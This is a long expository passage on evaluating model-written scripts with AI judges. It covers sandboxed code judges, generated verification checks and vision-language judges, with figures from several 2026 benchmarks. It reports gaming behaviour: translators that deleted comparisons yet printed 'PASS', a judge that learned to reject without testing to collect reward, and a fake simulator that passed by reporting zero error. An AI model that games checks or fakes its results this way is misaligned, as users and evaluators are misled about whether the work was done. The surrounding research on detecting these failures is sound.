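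A judge can also read the logs, the messages a program writes as it runs. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), which examines how models repair programs, counts file paths, line numbers and stack traces (the chain of calls that led to an error) as useful feedback. Missing packages, timeouts without a trace and general messages such as "All tests passed" are less useful. A missing package is often a reason for the judge to fix the sandbox and rerun the script, since the user's computer may well have the package.

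Printed values are more direct evidence of whether the script did its task. If the sales script prints its twelve totals, a judge can compare them with totals it calculates itself. It can also check whether the image file exists and opens, or how many rows a table has.

The last kind of evidence is the state that the run leaves behind, such as changed database records or settings. In a 3D program, it can include relations between objects that no picture shows. State is usually better evidence than text. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a simulated bank customer asks about a rebate, and the agent must verify her identity and record the verification. The researchers deleted the verification step from a correct run. One automatic check still accepted the run because the conversation contained her date of birth. Another searched the database for the verification record, found none and rejected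 the run. A log line reading "chart saved" deserves the same caution, because a script can print it without saving anything.

### 117 disputed passes in scientific code translation

Some scripts exit cleanly but still fail their task, like the one that saved a blank sales chart. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) tried to measure how often this happens when models translate scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three frameworks for parallel computing. They used 30 programs, three models and two translation systems, and got 999 translations with output to examine.

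The first check was mechanical and passed a translation if the code compiled, the program exited with code zero and the output contained no failure marker. If a program timed out, the researchers' system shrank the test input and ran it again. This check passed 700 translations.

DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged all 999, using each original program and the output of its translation. Its instructions set a stricter standard: the program had to do the intended computation, a printed "PASS" needed supporting evidence, and unverifiable output counted as a failure. It rejected 117 of the 700, or one in six.

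| Reason for rejection | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder code | 31 | The program fills its output with zeros |
| Numerical error | 28 | An image is off by 255 in every colour channel |
| Verification skipped | 25 | The program prints "PASS" after the translator removed the comparison with the reference |
| Wrong parameter | 12 | The code fixes a value at 0.3 when the test supplies 0.001 |
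| Index, buffer or memory error | 9 | The code ignores the colour dimension |
| Random-number error | 4 | One seed per thread instead of one per element |
| Main computation never ran | 2 | The reported running time isn't a number |
| Other | 6 | |

Shen and colleagues call these 117 cases false positives but report no human review of them, so the figure counts disagreements between two automatic checks. The examples look convincing, and a person could confirm most of them quickly. Still, the real number of wrong passes could be lower, because the judge was instructed to fail anything it could not verify, or higher, because it may have missed faults among the 583 translations it accepted. A person would have to label a random sample from each group to find out.

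Two other results are weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than they seem. The judge's median confidence was 0.95, but nobody compared its confidence with correct labels. It also accepted nothing that the mechanical check had rejected, which is unsurprising because its instructions told it to treat failure markers and missing output as failures.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was also one of the three translators, so it judged some of its own work. Of the translations that had passed the first check, it rejected 24% of its own and 13% of those by the other two models. These rates show no obvious leniency towards its own work, although the higher rate may only mean that its translations had more faults.

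### The same judge with and without a sandbox

The clearest comparison is in *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Models judged solutions to programming-contest problems, first from the problem and the code alone, then with a sandbox where they could write and run their own tests. They never saw the official tests or a reference solution.

USACO-Judge is a collection of 900 programs written by people and models, with two failing programs for every working one. UOJ-Bench contains only faulty programs. Those in its hard set passed the standard tests, but another user later found an input that made each one fail.

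| Judge | Evidence | USACO-Judge accuracy: easy | USACO-Judge accuracy: hard | UOJ-Bench programs rejected: easy | UOJ-Bench programs rejected: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Code only | 66.4% | 64.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| | With sandbox | 85.6% | 65.3% | 71.8% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Code only | 74.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| | With sandbox | 96.3% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 63.2% |

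Qwen's code-only verdicts were no more accurate overall than rejecting everything, which would score 66.7% on USACO-Judge. The sandbox helped a great deal on easy problems. On hard ones, it barely helped Qwen but raised DeepSeek's score by nine points.

On UOJ-Bench, both judges accepted more faulty programs once they could run them in a sandbox. Qwen's false acceptance rate on the hard set rose from 12% to 33%, although it also found an input that really broke the program in 31% of cases, up from 11%. Without the sandbox, it had mostly rejected these programs without being able to show a fault. It probably accepted more of them with the sandbox because they passed a few tests, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and the judge also had more turns.

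Weak judges can misread what a run shows. Berman and colleagues, whose physics programs showed the largest gains for the weakest judge, also replaced the comments in some programs with comments from an unrelated one. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking then accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running them. Across the experiment, running the code barely changed how often this judge scored a broken program above its valid counterpart (12% before and 13% after). With thinking on, running the code reduced the rate from 15% to 6%. Gemini 3.7 Flash needed fewer actions and tended to run specific diagnostic tests rather than repeatedly change the simulation.

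Models can also learn not to use the sandbox. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen as a judge and rewarded only correct verdicts, its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one. Because 85% of the training programs were failures, it could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without testing them. The researchers then cut the reward for a correct rejection to 0.05 and added 0.75 for an input that broke the program. The resulting judge, Arbiter, reached 94.2% accuracy on the easy part of USACO-Judge and 84.5% on the hard part.

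They also tried an extra penalty for accepting a failing program, but left it out of the final version. The published figures for the hard part imply that the penalty lowered false acceptance from about 11% to 7% and raised false rejection from 23% to 37%.

Arbiter can prove that a program is wrong by finding a valid input that breaks it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is right. In two cases, Arbiter broke programs that the official tests had accepted.

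### Writing a check instead of giving an opinion

A breaking input tests one program, but a model can also write a complete check, a small program that returns pass or fail for any attempt at the task. The procedure is roughly as follows.

1. The model reads the task and explores the files or database, before it has seen any attempt.
2. It works out what a correct result must satisfy and what evidence the check will be able to read.
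3. It writes the check and tries it on examples it has made up, some of which should pass and some fail.
4. The check is then final, and it runs on every attempt.

A check like this normally gives the same result each time, and a person can read it to see why something failed. A model's verdict can be less stable. Zhang and colleagues examined MCP-Atlas, a benchmark whose official grader is a model. They ran the grader twice on identical answers with its randomness setting at zero, and the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

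For the sales chart, a check could compute the twelve totals from sales.csv, but it couldn't easily read the bar heights from an image. It would have to leave the heights unchecked or require the script to save its totals too. The user never asked for saved totals, so requiring them would reject correct scripts that save only the chart.

Mistakes of this kind turn out to be common. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write checks for 222 tasks and ran them on 4,993 hidden cases. The 1,566 valid cases included reference solutions, versions with harmless changes and different ways of doing the task. The invalid ones included ordinary errors and attempts to trick the check. Depending on the model, the checks accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. (A check that crashed or gave no verdict counted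 as wrong in both groups.)

GPT-6-astra had the best overall balance, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did better still when it worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accepting 75.8% of valid solutions and rejecting 90.4% of invalid ones. The type of task also had a large effect.

| What the check examines | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
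|---|---|---|
| The functions a model called | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| The actions taken or the state left behind | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to a code repository | 40.2% | 90.6% |

These are averages over the 19 models. Checks on code and state are the most relevant to scripts, and they rejected most of the valid work.

False rejections are easier to manage than the averages suggest. In the nine models with detailed records, between 87.9% and 96.0% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every case. In one batch of 222 checks by GPT-6-astra, 75 did this. The published averages imply that the other 147 accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones. Trying each check on a single correct solution would have exposed nearly all of the 75. Someone with a new task may not have a correct solution, but can often make a tiny example by hand, such as a sales file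 with three orders.

The useless checks also make the rejection figures look better than they are. On tasks involving state, GPT-5.6-sol's checks accepted none of the attempts to trick them, but only 23% of the valid solutions.

*Veritas* studies generated checks and presents a system for writing them. The system gives a coding agent three aids: a list of the evidence that the check will receive, a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline operations, and nine principles for writing checks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with seven ordinary coding agents, all using the model GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official verdicts on four benchmarks using kappa, again counting a missing verdict as wrong. Veritas had the highest kappa on all four, beating the best ordinary agent by 0.03 to 0.08. Two runs of the same agent on one benchmark differed by 0.08,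 so the smaller leads may be due to chance.

On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, every version was much better at rejecting bad work than at accepting the reference solution.

| | Seven ordinary agents | Veritas | Claude Code with the three aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions accepted | 30–42% | 45% | 52% |
| Runs that did nothing, rejected | 64–94% | 97% | 100% |
| Incomplete or damaged results, rejected | 63–91% | 89% | 94% |

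Some of the ordinary agents often failed to deliver a working check, which lowers all their figures. Such failures explain little of Veritas's result, because it left only 7 of 189 cases without a verdict. It must therefore have rejected at least 11 of the 18 reference solutions that it didn't accept. Since these tasks involve complicated environments, the figures may not apply to simple scripts.

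### How correct work fails a generated check

Many of these checks enforce rules that the task doesn't contain. Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checks by GPT-6-astra to specific conditions of this kind. One check allowed only a fixed list of banking operations and left out a harmless lookup that the task permitted, so it failed all nine valid solutions. Another used keywords to identify three office products, but its list lacked headphones. A third rejected any code change in a file named `__init__.py`, where the correct fix belonged. Others accepted a currency or a device number in only one format. The researchers picked these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

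The models had tested their checks, but the tests couldn't reveal the mistakes. In eight of the 16 cases, the made-up solutions already followed the unnecessary rule. In the other eight, no made-up solution passed, but the model submitted its check anyway. Each model could run things in the task's environment only 20 times. With one coding tool, a higher reasoning setting raised the number of tasks on which GPT-6-astra used all 20 runs from 4 to 77 of 127, but its overall score barely changed.

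A check can also reject correct work because the task leaves something unstated. In one *Veritas* case, an airline customer wanted to use her free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gave her one bag, but the model writing the check couldn't see the policy. Claude Code looked at existing bookings of the same fare type and found no bags on any of them, so its check required zero bags. With the rule library, it found a related rule for another fare, inferred that she was entitled to one bag, and accepted the correct booking.

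Extra information can make checks worse, though. On the customer-service benchmark that includes this case, Veritas scored 0.79. With its evidence list and rule library but without its writing principles, it scored 0.25, well below the 0.56 of the same agent with no aids. The version without the principles wrote more requirements and rejected more correct work. One of the removed principles is to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong.

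Sometimes the model guesses the answer. One task asks for the positions of an unnamed feature in six protein sequences, and only one answer is correct. Qwen3.7-Plus, in an ordinary coding tool, fitted a rule to the example data, treated the rule's output as the answer and rejected the reference solution. Under Veritas, the same model checked the format and required every position to hold the right kind of amino acid. This check accepted the reference solution, but it would also accept a wrong answer that met both conditions.

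Where the task allows it, a better option is to create an input with a known answer. For a program that locates damage on a metal plate, one ordinary agent's check tested only whether the result was a point on the plate, so it passed a placeholder that always returned the centre. Veritas's check altered the sensor data to imitate damage at three chosen points and required the program to locate each one to within 3 cm. The same method would work on the sales scripts. If a made-up sales.csv had 2024 orders a thousand times larger than those of 2025, the script with the wrong sums would draw bars that were clearly wrong.

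### Failures that belong to the check

Checks that experts have long worked on can also be faulty. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents repair old software that no longer runs or rebuild engineering programs from public specifications. While building and auditing it, the researchers logged 28 defects in their own hidden checks. Of these, 24 made the checks reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

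This is a count of defects, so it doesn't show what share of apparent script failures come from faulty checks. The 24-to-2 split may also partly reflect that people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than an undeserved pass. Zhang and colleagues looked for wrong passes by running official checks on solutions with deliberate faults, and found many. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed.

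Liu and colleagues found several of the defects by solving each case with the method prescribed in the specification. Four error limits were tighter than that method could achieve, so no agent could have met them by following the specification.

Agreement between failed attempts was another sign that the reference might be wrong. Three models produced exactly the same foreign-currency figures, which contradicted the reference because it had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement isn't proof, since in another case four attempts agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the task had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring it, and the grading program had not.

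The two wrong passes had simpler causes. One check required only 90% of cases to pass, so a circuit design tool could get 12 of 13 designs right and still earn full marks, although the thirteenth was provably wrong. The other check was for a fluid simulator, and a 134-line program that simulated nothing passed every test once the researchers had renamed one field in its output. The program calculated its answers from formulas in the specification and reported its own error measure as zero. Such a gap becomes more dangerous when a system keeps generating attempts until one passes.

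The simulator check relied on an error measure reported by the program it was grading. The check for a circuit-layout task in the same benchmark recalculated the wire length from the submitted layout and compared it with the reported figure. A check on the sales script should likewise calculate the monthly totals from sales.csv, even if the script prints its own.

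## Judging the rendered result with a vision-language model

A check written in code can recalculate the twelve monthly totals in a bar chart, but it can't easily detect whether the legend hides the December bar. That requires looking at the image, which a vision-language model can do. The same applies to scripts that make web pages, 3D objects or animations, where what appears on the screen is most of what the user asked for.

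### From script to verdict

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Run the script. If it crashes or leaves nothing to look at, it fails, and the judge model never sees it.
2. Render the result. One image is enough for a static chart. A 3D object needs several viewpoints, and an interactive page needs clicks as well.
3. If the result moves, record a video and choose which frames the judge will see.
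4. Give the judge the images and a list of verification questions, each about one requirement.
5. Combine the answers into a verdict or a score.

*3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) has models write scripts for the 3D program Blender and renders every object from the same four angles, a quarter-turn apart. This treats every script alike, but a small or hidden part may not show up in any of the four images. *Code4Scene* (Ye, Mantri and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents build large scenes in Unreal Engine, a game engine, from a written description. To avoid missing such parts, it adds views chosen for each requirement. For example, to check a requirement about colourful awnings, the evaluator finds the awnings in the engine's list of objects and points a camera at them. It reads what it can directly from the engine, such as how many objects of a kind exist, and uses the vision-language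 model only for what remains.

With video, the evaluator must also choose which frames to show the judge. In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for Python scripts that animate physical events in 10 to 20 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, or 300 to 600 frames. A judge that looks at two frames per second sees 20 to 40 of them, enough to follow a rolling ball but perhaps not to see whether it touched the wall before turning back. The script also controls the camera in these animations, so it is at fault if the ball leaves the picture. When a script produces a 3D file instead, the fault may lie in the evaluator's choice of camera view.

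The questions need to cover how objects are arranged as well as whether they are present. Ye and colleagues looked at 387 spatial requirements whose relevant objects had all been confirmed present by separate checks, and their evaluator found 74 (19%) unmet. If the questions had covered only the presence of houses, a canal and a bridge, scenes with the bridge in the wrong place would have passed.

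### A particle in a dome

The benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, SimuScene, contains 7,659 written scenarios from five areas of physics, with 334 of them set aside for testing. One scenario describes a charged particle at the base of a clear dome lined with fine sandpaper. When released, it spirals upwards along the inner surface and gradually slows down. The judge receives the video and seven statements to mark true or false:

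- a hemispherical dome is present
- the particle starts at its base
- it moves along the inner surface
- its path is a spiral
- it visibly slows as it rises
- it takes a visible time to reach the top
- it reaches the top

GPT-4o wrote the statements under rules meant to make them answerable by eye. Each had to concern something visible in the video and could not involve exact numbers, on-screen text or irrelevant details of appearance. DeepSeek-R1 then checked whether the statements, if all true, would be enough to establish the whole motion. If not, the list went back for revision. People reviewed all 334 test scenarios and corrected the faulty ones. They also inspected 100 of the unreviewed training examples and found that 84 met the same standards. Most of the other 16 had ambiguous descriptions or failed to check something important.

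The DeepSeek-R1 check looks for missing questions, so it can't catch a question that requires more than the scenario describes. One question for the dome scenario requires the particle to reach the top, but the description says only that it spirals upwards and slows. A script in which friction stops the particle halfway would fit the description and fail the test. Wang and colleagues show a video for this scenario that the judge failed on this point, and they present it as evidence of the judge's reliability. Jin and Chen found that code judges also add requirements that the task doesn't contain. Here the added requirement is in the question list, so using a better model as the judge wouldn't remove it.

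Leaving out numbers also lets numerical errors through. A ramp drawn at 30 degrees instead of 60 can pass, and Wang and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't measure numerical accuracy. Similar questions about the sales chart would confirm that it has twelve labelled bars but wouldn't catch the script with the wrong sums.

The judge's instructions cover several doubtful cases. Simple shapes may stand for real objects. If the video shows no container, the edge of the picture counts as one. If an object is partly hidden, the judge may infer its motion from its surroundings. But when the evidence is insufficient, the answer must be "false". For each statement, the judge writes a short analysis before its answer, so the reasoning can inform the verdict. Jin and Chen's prompts didn't allow this.

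### All must pass, or a share of the points

Under Wang and colleagues' all-must-pass rule, a video passes only if the judge marks every statement true. They also tried training on a fractional score, the share of statements marked true. A dome video with everything right except the spiral fails the all-must-pass rule but gets a fractional score of 6/7, or 86%.

Converting a fractional score to a yes or no requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Suppose a task has eight requirements. The judge wrongly denies 3% of the requirements that a script meets and wrongly confirms 20% of those it doesn't, and its mistakes are independent.

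| Script | All 8 must pass | 7 of 8 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement | Rejected 22% of the time | Rejected 2% of the time |
| Misses one requirement | Accepted 16% of the time | Accepted 84% of the time |
| Misses two requirements | Accepted 3% of the time | Accepted 31% of the time |

Allowing one "no" almost eliminates false rejections, but it also passes most scripts that miss a requirement. The strict rule is usually the better starting point for deciding whether a script did its task, provided the task contains every requirement on the list. The fractional score is more useful for seeing how close a failed script came.

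The strict rule fails more correct scripts as the list of questions grows. If the judge wrongly denies each met requirement with probability e, a correct script with M requirements fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)^M. At an error rate of 3% per question, a correct script fails 11% of the time with four questions and 31% with twelve, the shortest and longest lists in SimuScene. Two equally good scripts can therefore have quite different chances of passing because one scenario has more questions.

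In *Code4Scene*, a prompt contains 58 checkable requirements on average. If a scene had to pass all 58, the same 3% error on each would lead to 83% of perfect scenes being rejected, so Ye and colleagues need the fractional score they use.

- Each requirement gets one point if met and none if not, with partial points for some measurements taken from the engine.
- The evaluator averages the points within each clause of the prompt, so that a clause with many small details doesn't dominate.
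- It then averages the clauses within four groups (identity and environment, content and quantity, attributes and materials, spatial composition) and weights the groups.
- The result counts for 20% of the final score. A judgment of the whole scene from four overview images counts for 60%, and mechanical checks for floating or intersecting objects count for the other 20%.

The overview score also can't exceed 0.40 out of 1 if the evaluator finds a specific severe defect in the geometry in at least two views, with confidence of at least 0.8. This prevents some scenes with a glaring fault from getting a respectable total.

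On average, each checklist item accounts for about a third of one percent of the final score. That is fine for ranking agents, but a score of 0.78 is of little use to someone who asked for a bridge and didn't get one.

Ye and colleagues also let the judge answer "unknown" when it can't see what it needs. The evaluator can then try another view and ask for a final yes or no. A requirement that stays unresolved earns no points, but the evaluator separately reports how much of the checklist it could decide. SimuScene's judge has to answer "false" in the same situation, so someone trying to repair the script can't tell from its output whether an object is missing or the judge couldn't make it out.

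### The same model with the video and with the code

SimuScene tests more directly than most papers whether seeing the rendered result helps a judge. DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight scripts for each of the 334 test scenarios, and 2,136 of the 2,672 scripts produced a playable video. Two doctoral students in computer vision judged whether each video faithfully showed the motion described in the text. They agreed on 87% of the videos and settled the others by discussion.

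Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model, then judged the same scripts twice, once from the video and once from the source code. The published counts are enough to calculate both error rates.

| | From the video | From the code |
|---|---|---|
| Working scripts accepted | 613 | 266 |
| Failing scripts rejected | 1,263 | 1,209 |
| Failing scripts accepted | 108 | 162 |
| Working scripts rejected | 152 | 499 |
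| False acceptance rate | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| False rejection rate | 19.9% | 65.2% |
| Precision of acceptance | 85.0% | 62.1% |
| Agreement | 87.8% | 69.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Seeing the video made the judge much better, by more than the agreement figures suggest. People rejected 64.2% of these videos, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them that often. When the judge read the code, its agreement with people was less than five percentage points higher than that.

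Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to optimism in the code judge. It can't see the motion, so it passes physically implausible results, and it may give credit to code that would never render. On this sample, however, the code judge wrongly rejected 499 scripts, almost two-thirds of those that worked, and wrongly accepted only 162.

The comparison leaves out the 536 scripts that produced no playable video, where a lenient judge would do the most damage. The video procedure fails them automatically, while a judge reading the code might accept some. Even if it had accepted all 536, its false acceptance rate would be 37%, still well below its false rejection rate, although false acceptances would outnumber false rejections by 698 to 499. For somebody who runs every script first and uses the judge only on those that produce a video, the correct scripts that the judge rejects are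 the bigger concern.

The code judge was harsh partly because it had to answer two extra questions, whether the code would run and whether it would save a video. Every script in the sample had done both, so any "no" to these questions was a mistake, and a single "no" was enough to reject the script. The other questions were also easier to answer by viewing the result than by reading the code. It is easy to see that a particle "visibly" slows down, but a judge with only the code has to work out the particle's positions over time and then decide whether the change would be noticeable.

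The all-must-pass rule magnifies these mistakes. If every scenario had eight statements and errors were independent, the video judge would need to deny only 2.7% of true statements to reach its false rejection rate. The code judge, with ten questions, would need to deny 10%. Real errors aren't independent, since a judge that fails to recognise the dome will probably get several answers wrong, but a moderate difference on each question can still become a very large difference in verdicts.

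Using the same model for both tests makes the comparison of evidence fair, but other models might not gain as much from video. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is an older model, and current ones read code better, as Berman and colleagues found with short physics programs, though their judges didn't have to predict what a viewer would see. Using video is also slower. Training steps averaged 579 seconds with rendering and visual judgment, compared with 296 seconds when the judge read only the code.

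Wang and colleagues tried three other vision-language models on the videos, and these agreed with people 83.4% to 84.5% of the time. One was Qwen3-VL-235B, a newer and larger model from the same family as the best performer. The best performer's 87.8% agreement is probably slightly too high an estimate for new videos, because the researchers picked it from the four models using the same labels on which they report its agreement. The figure is encouragingly close to the 87% agreement between the two students, but the two aren't quite equivalent, because the judge was compared with labels the students had discussed, while the students were compared with each other before any discussion.

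The researchers also sorted the judge's disagreements with people by cause. In 36% of them, it matched the wrong thing in the video to an object in the text or failed to find the object. For instance, it missed a plate that people saw beneath a charged ball. In another 35%, it misread the motion, such as by failing to detect that a ball of ice was melting. In 19%, it treated something important that happened outside the picture as if it had stayed inside, which can lead to a false acceptance. The remaining cases were mistakes about whether objects touched (6%) or which way they moved (4%).

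Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The counts give 260 disagreements, but the analysis of causes covers 252. The counts also imply that the video judge passed 27% of all 2,672 scripts, whereas the paper's main results report a 21.5% pass rate for DeepSeek-R1. The main results may come from a different set of runs. Neither mismatch is large enough to change the comparison between video and code, but the error rates are probably less precise than their decimal places suggest.

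### Choosing the better of two objects

The students who labelled SimuScene decided whether each video met the requirements in the text. Much of the other evidence on visual judges comes from people who chose the better of two results. Those choices don't show whether either result succeeded, because one can be clearly better than the other even when both have failed.

Gao and colleagues collected their votes on a public website. Visitors saw a description of an object, sometimes with reference images, and two anonymous 3D models in plain grey that they could rotate and zoom. They could choose either model, a tie, or "both bad". Four Google vision-language models then judged 2,508 of these pairs under two conditions. In one, they saw four images of each object, plus any reference images. In the other, they read the two Blender scripts and predicted, without running them, which would produce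 the better object. The researchers randomised the order of each pair so that any bias towards the first or second position wouldn't favour either candidate.

| Judge | Images, all votes | Code, all votes | Images, clear choices | Code, clear choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 51.7% | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2% | 56.9% | 75.6% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 63.0% | 52.6% | 74.7% | 62.6% |
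| Gemma 4 31B | 62.5% | 55.4% | 74.0% | 65.6% |

The figures show how often the judge agreed with the human vote. "Clear choices" are the pairs on which the person and the judge each picked a side. Random guessing among the four possible answers would score 25% over all votes and about 50% on the clear choices. Always giving the most common answer would score 44.1% over all votes.

Every judge did better with images than with code, by 7 to 13 points over all votes and 8 to 12 points on the clear choices. Kappa on the clear choices ranged from 0.48 to 0.54 with images and from 0.25 to 0.35 with code. So the code contains some information about which object will look better, but it is better to render both objects and judge the images. All the pairs came from scripts that had run successfully, so the code judges did not have to predict crashes.

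The 77% figure is hard to assess because Gao and colleagues don't report how often two voters agreed about the same pair. If people often disagree, even a perfect judge couldn't get close to 100%. The judges were also given only four fixed views, while voters could turn an object round and find a gap that none of those views showed.

The rare "both bad" verdicts are the most relevant to whether a script worked. People voted "both bad" 199 times. When given images, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave this verdict 153 times, and the other three judges gave it between 23 and 44 times each. When given code, the four judges gave it only ten times in total, out of about 10,000 verdicts. They nearly always named a winner or, in Gemini 3.1 Pro's case, called a tie. Anyone who uses pairwise judging to choose among candidate scripts therefore needs a separate test of whether the winner is acceptable.

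### Ranking models is easier than judging scripts

A judge can rank models well while getting many individual scripts wrong, because some of its errors cancel out in an average. In the SimuScene comparison, the video judge passed 33.8% of the videos and people passed 35.8%, even though the judge misjudged 12% of them. This canceling doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular script worked.

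In *3DCodeBench*, Gao and colleagues measured how closely each generated object resembled a reference object, using SigLIP-2, a model that converts images into lists of numbers that a program can compare. Across 12 models, the correlation between a model's average similarity and its rating from human votes was 0.964, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Yet SigLIP-2 doesn't check any of the task's requirements. It also needs a reference object, which a user with a new task doesn't have.

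*Code4Scene* compares a judge most directly with the people it is supposed to imitate. Student annotators ranked sets of three scenes from best to worst, based on four overview images of each scene, and three different annotators ranked each set. The study covered 16 prompts and seven agents. Ye and colleagues held back four of the prompts to test their scoring policy. On these, the score agreed with an individual annotator's preference 79.37% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 80.95% of the time. The score matched a consensus calculated from all the rankings for 86.90% of pairs.

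The evaluator appears about level with a person, since 79.37% and 80.95% differ by only four comparisons in 252, but with four prompts neither figure is precise. Ye and colleagues had also used all 16 prompts in earlier exploration, so they describe the test as internal validation and don't claim that it shows how the score would perform on unseen prompts. The score also includes the engine's measurements of support and collisions, so the agreement can't be attributed to the vision-language model alone.

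The human reference also has limits. The annotators ranked the three scenes by "Overall Task Success", but they couldn't give ties or say that all three had failed, so their rankings show relative preference rather than whether any scene succeeded. They also saw the same four overview images that the judge used for most of its score. If a building hid the spot where a bridge was missing in all four images, the annotators and the judge could both miss the error and still agree perfectly.

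The overview score has four parts: match to the prompt, layout, style and atmosphere, and completeness. The researchers also calculated which weights on these parts would best reproduce the annotators' individual preferences on the other 12 prompts. The best fit put all the weight on style and atmosphere. Ye and colleagues didn't adopt these weights, and kept 40% of the overview score for the match to the prompt. With so few prompts, and four scores that probably rise and fall together, the exact split means little. But a judge tuned only to agree with people's preferences could reward the scene with the nicest atmosphere, whether or not it has the bridge.

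## What visual judges miss and how to check their claims

A vision-language model can miss part of a result because the pictures it is given don't show it, and it can report something that isn't there. Bakshi (2026) encountered both problems in *WorldBench* while building a judge for 3D worlds that models write as web pages.

Five models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each wrote code for one world from the same 2,000-word prompt. The prompt asks for a floating island built from cubes, with ten regions such as a jungle, a desert and a volcano, plus moving water, weather, day and night, and four seasons. Each world should contain 73 specific items, such as cacti in the desert. For each item, one model looked for the code that builds it, and another looked for it in pictures of the running world.

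| | Seen in the pictures | Not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Code found | 184 | 105 |
| Code not found | 10 | 66 |

The evidence from the code and the pictures conflicted for 115 of the 365 items, or 32%. A judge that only read code would credit 289 items, and one that only looked at pictures would credit 194. Most of the conflicting items had code but did not appear in any picture. Some of that code may never run, and some of the objects may have been outside every camera's view. Ten items were visible in a picture but not evident in the code. In one case, a stream visibly ran down a mountain, but the program drew it from a table of river coordinates that had no reference to the mountains.

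Nobody labelled the worlds by hand, so these counts measure how often the two kinds of evidence conflict, not how often either is wrong. The judges were small Google models (Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite assessed the pictures), and stronger models might avoid some of the mistakes described here.

### Outside the frame, or too small to see

A wide view fits the whole island into a picture 896 pixels across, which leaves very few pixels for a deer. A close view shows the deer but cuts off the river mouth. To get close views, Bakshi used a navigator, a model that clicks a region's name in the page's legend and then turns, pans or zooms the camera. The navigator could take up to eight actions per region.

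The judge detected 194 items in the close views and 178 in an overview and four fixed angles. It detected 42 items only in the close views, mostly small things such as animals, flowers and vines, and 26 only from further away, such as river mouths, swamp channels and mist. Using both sets of views would have covered 220 items.

Some of these differences may be chance. When Bakshi photographed and judged parts of one world again for another experiment, 7 of 32 unchanged items got a different verdict. At that rate, about 80 of the 365 items would change between two identical runs, which is more than the 68 that differed between the close and wide views. The kinds of item that changed in each direction make sense, so distance probably matters, but the experiment can't show how much.

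The navigator also gets lost, and it reached only five of the ten regions in the world written by Grok 4.7. Many items reported missing there may be present but not clearly pictured. An evaluator should check that it had a usable view before treating an unseen object as absent. Ye and colleagues' judge for Unreal Engine scenes handles this by returning "unknown" and requesting another view.

### Motion that the judge infers from a still picture

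A streak of rain looks the same in a still image whether it is falling or hanging in the air. A vision-language model will often label it as falling because rain usually falls.

To check reports of motion, Bakshi's evaluator holds the camera still and takes four pictures two seconds apart, then zooms out and takes three more. A program counts the pixels whose grey level changes by more than 24 steps out of 256. A report of motion earns credit only if at least 0.1% of the pixels changed. In Claude Fable 5.1's jungle, 38.4% of the pixels changed. In GPT-6 Astra's jungle, the judge reported "Vertical falling rain particles", but 0.0% of the pixels had changed, so the evaluator gave no credit.

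This check is good at rejecting claims of motion when the picture is frozen, but weaker at confirming them, because any change in the picture counts as motion. If a deer walks past frozen rain, the pixel count supports the claim that the rain is falling. Measuring only the part of the picture where the judge says it sees rain would be stricter. The check can also fail rain that works, since the prompt asks for weather that comes and goes, and the pictures may be taken during a dry spell.

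A video gives the judge more evidence, but the judge still has to interpret the motion. In SimuScene, the judge misread the motion in about a third of the cases where it disagreed with people.

### Slight changes in colour, brightness or value

Bakshi showed the judge four pictures of one world, one for each season, and the judge described them as identical. A program then measured the red and blue shares of the land's colour. The larger of the two changes from spring was 0.019 in summer, 0.035 in autumn and 0.024 in winter, all above the 0.015 threshold for a real change.

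It is debatable whether the judge was wrong. The prompt asks for seasons that change the tint of the light, and a shift of two percentage points might be too faint for a visitor to notice. The measurement proves that the colours changed, but whether the change is big enough to matter depends on the threshold. People would have to look at some of the pictures to show whether 0.015 is sensible. If the judge was wrong, a likely reason is that a model describes a picture mainly by the objects in it, and a slight tint leaves those in place.

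An earlier version of the judge made a clearer error when it called four pictures identical, even though one was about three times as bright as the others. Their average brightness was 11.9, 35.0, 11.6 and 11.5.

Judges do much better when they have the correct picture beside the one they are judging. In *Vision2Code*, Periasami, Wang and Dhingra (2026) asked models to reproduce charts, diagrams and other images by writing Python code. They then planted one error, such as a missing bar or a broken connection in a circuit, in each of 71 programs whose pictures two judges had both scored at least 4.5 out of 5. The judges scored different aspects of the picture separately.

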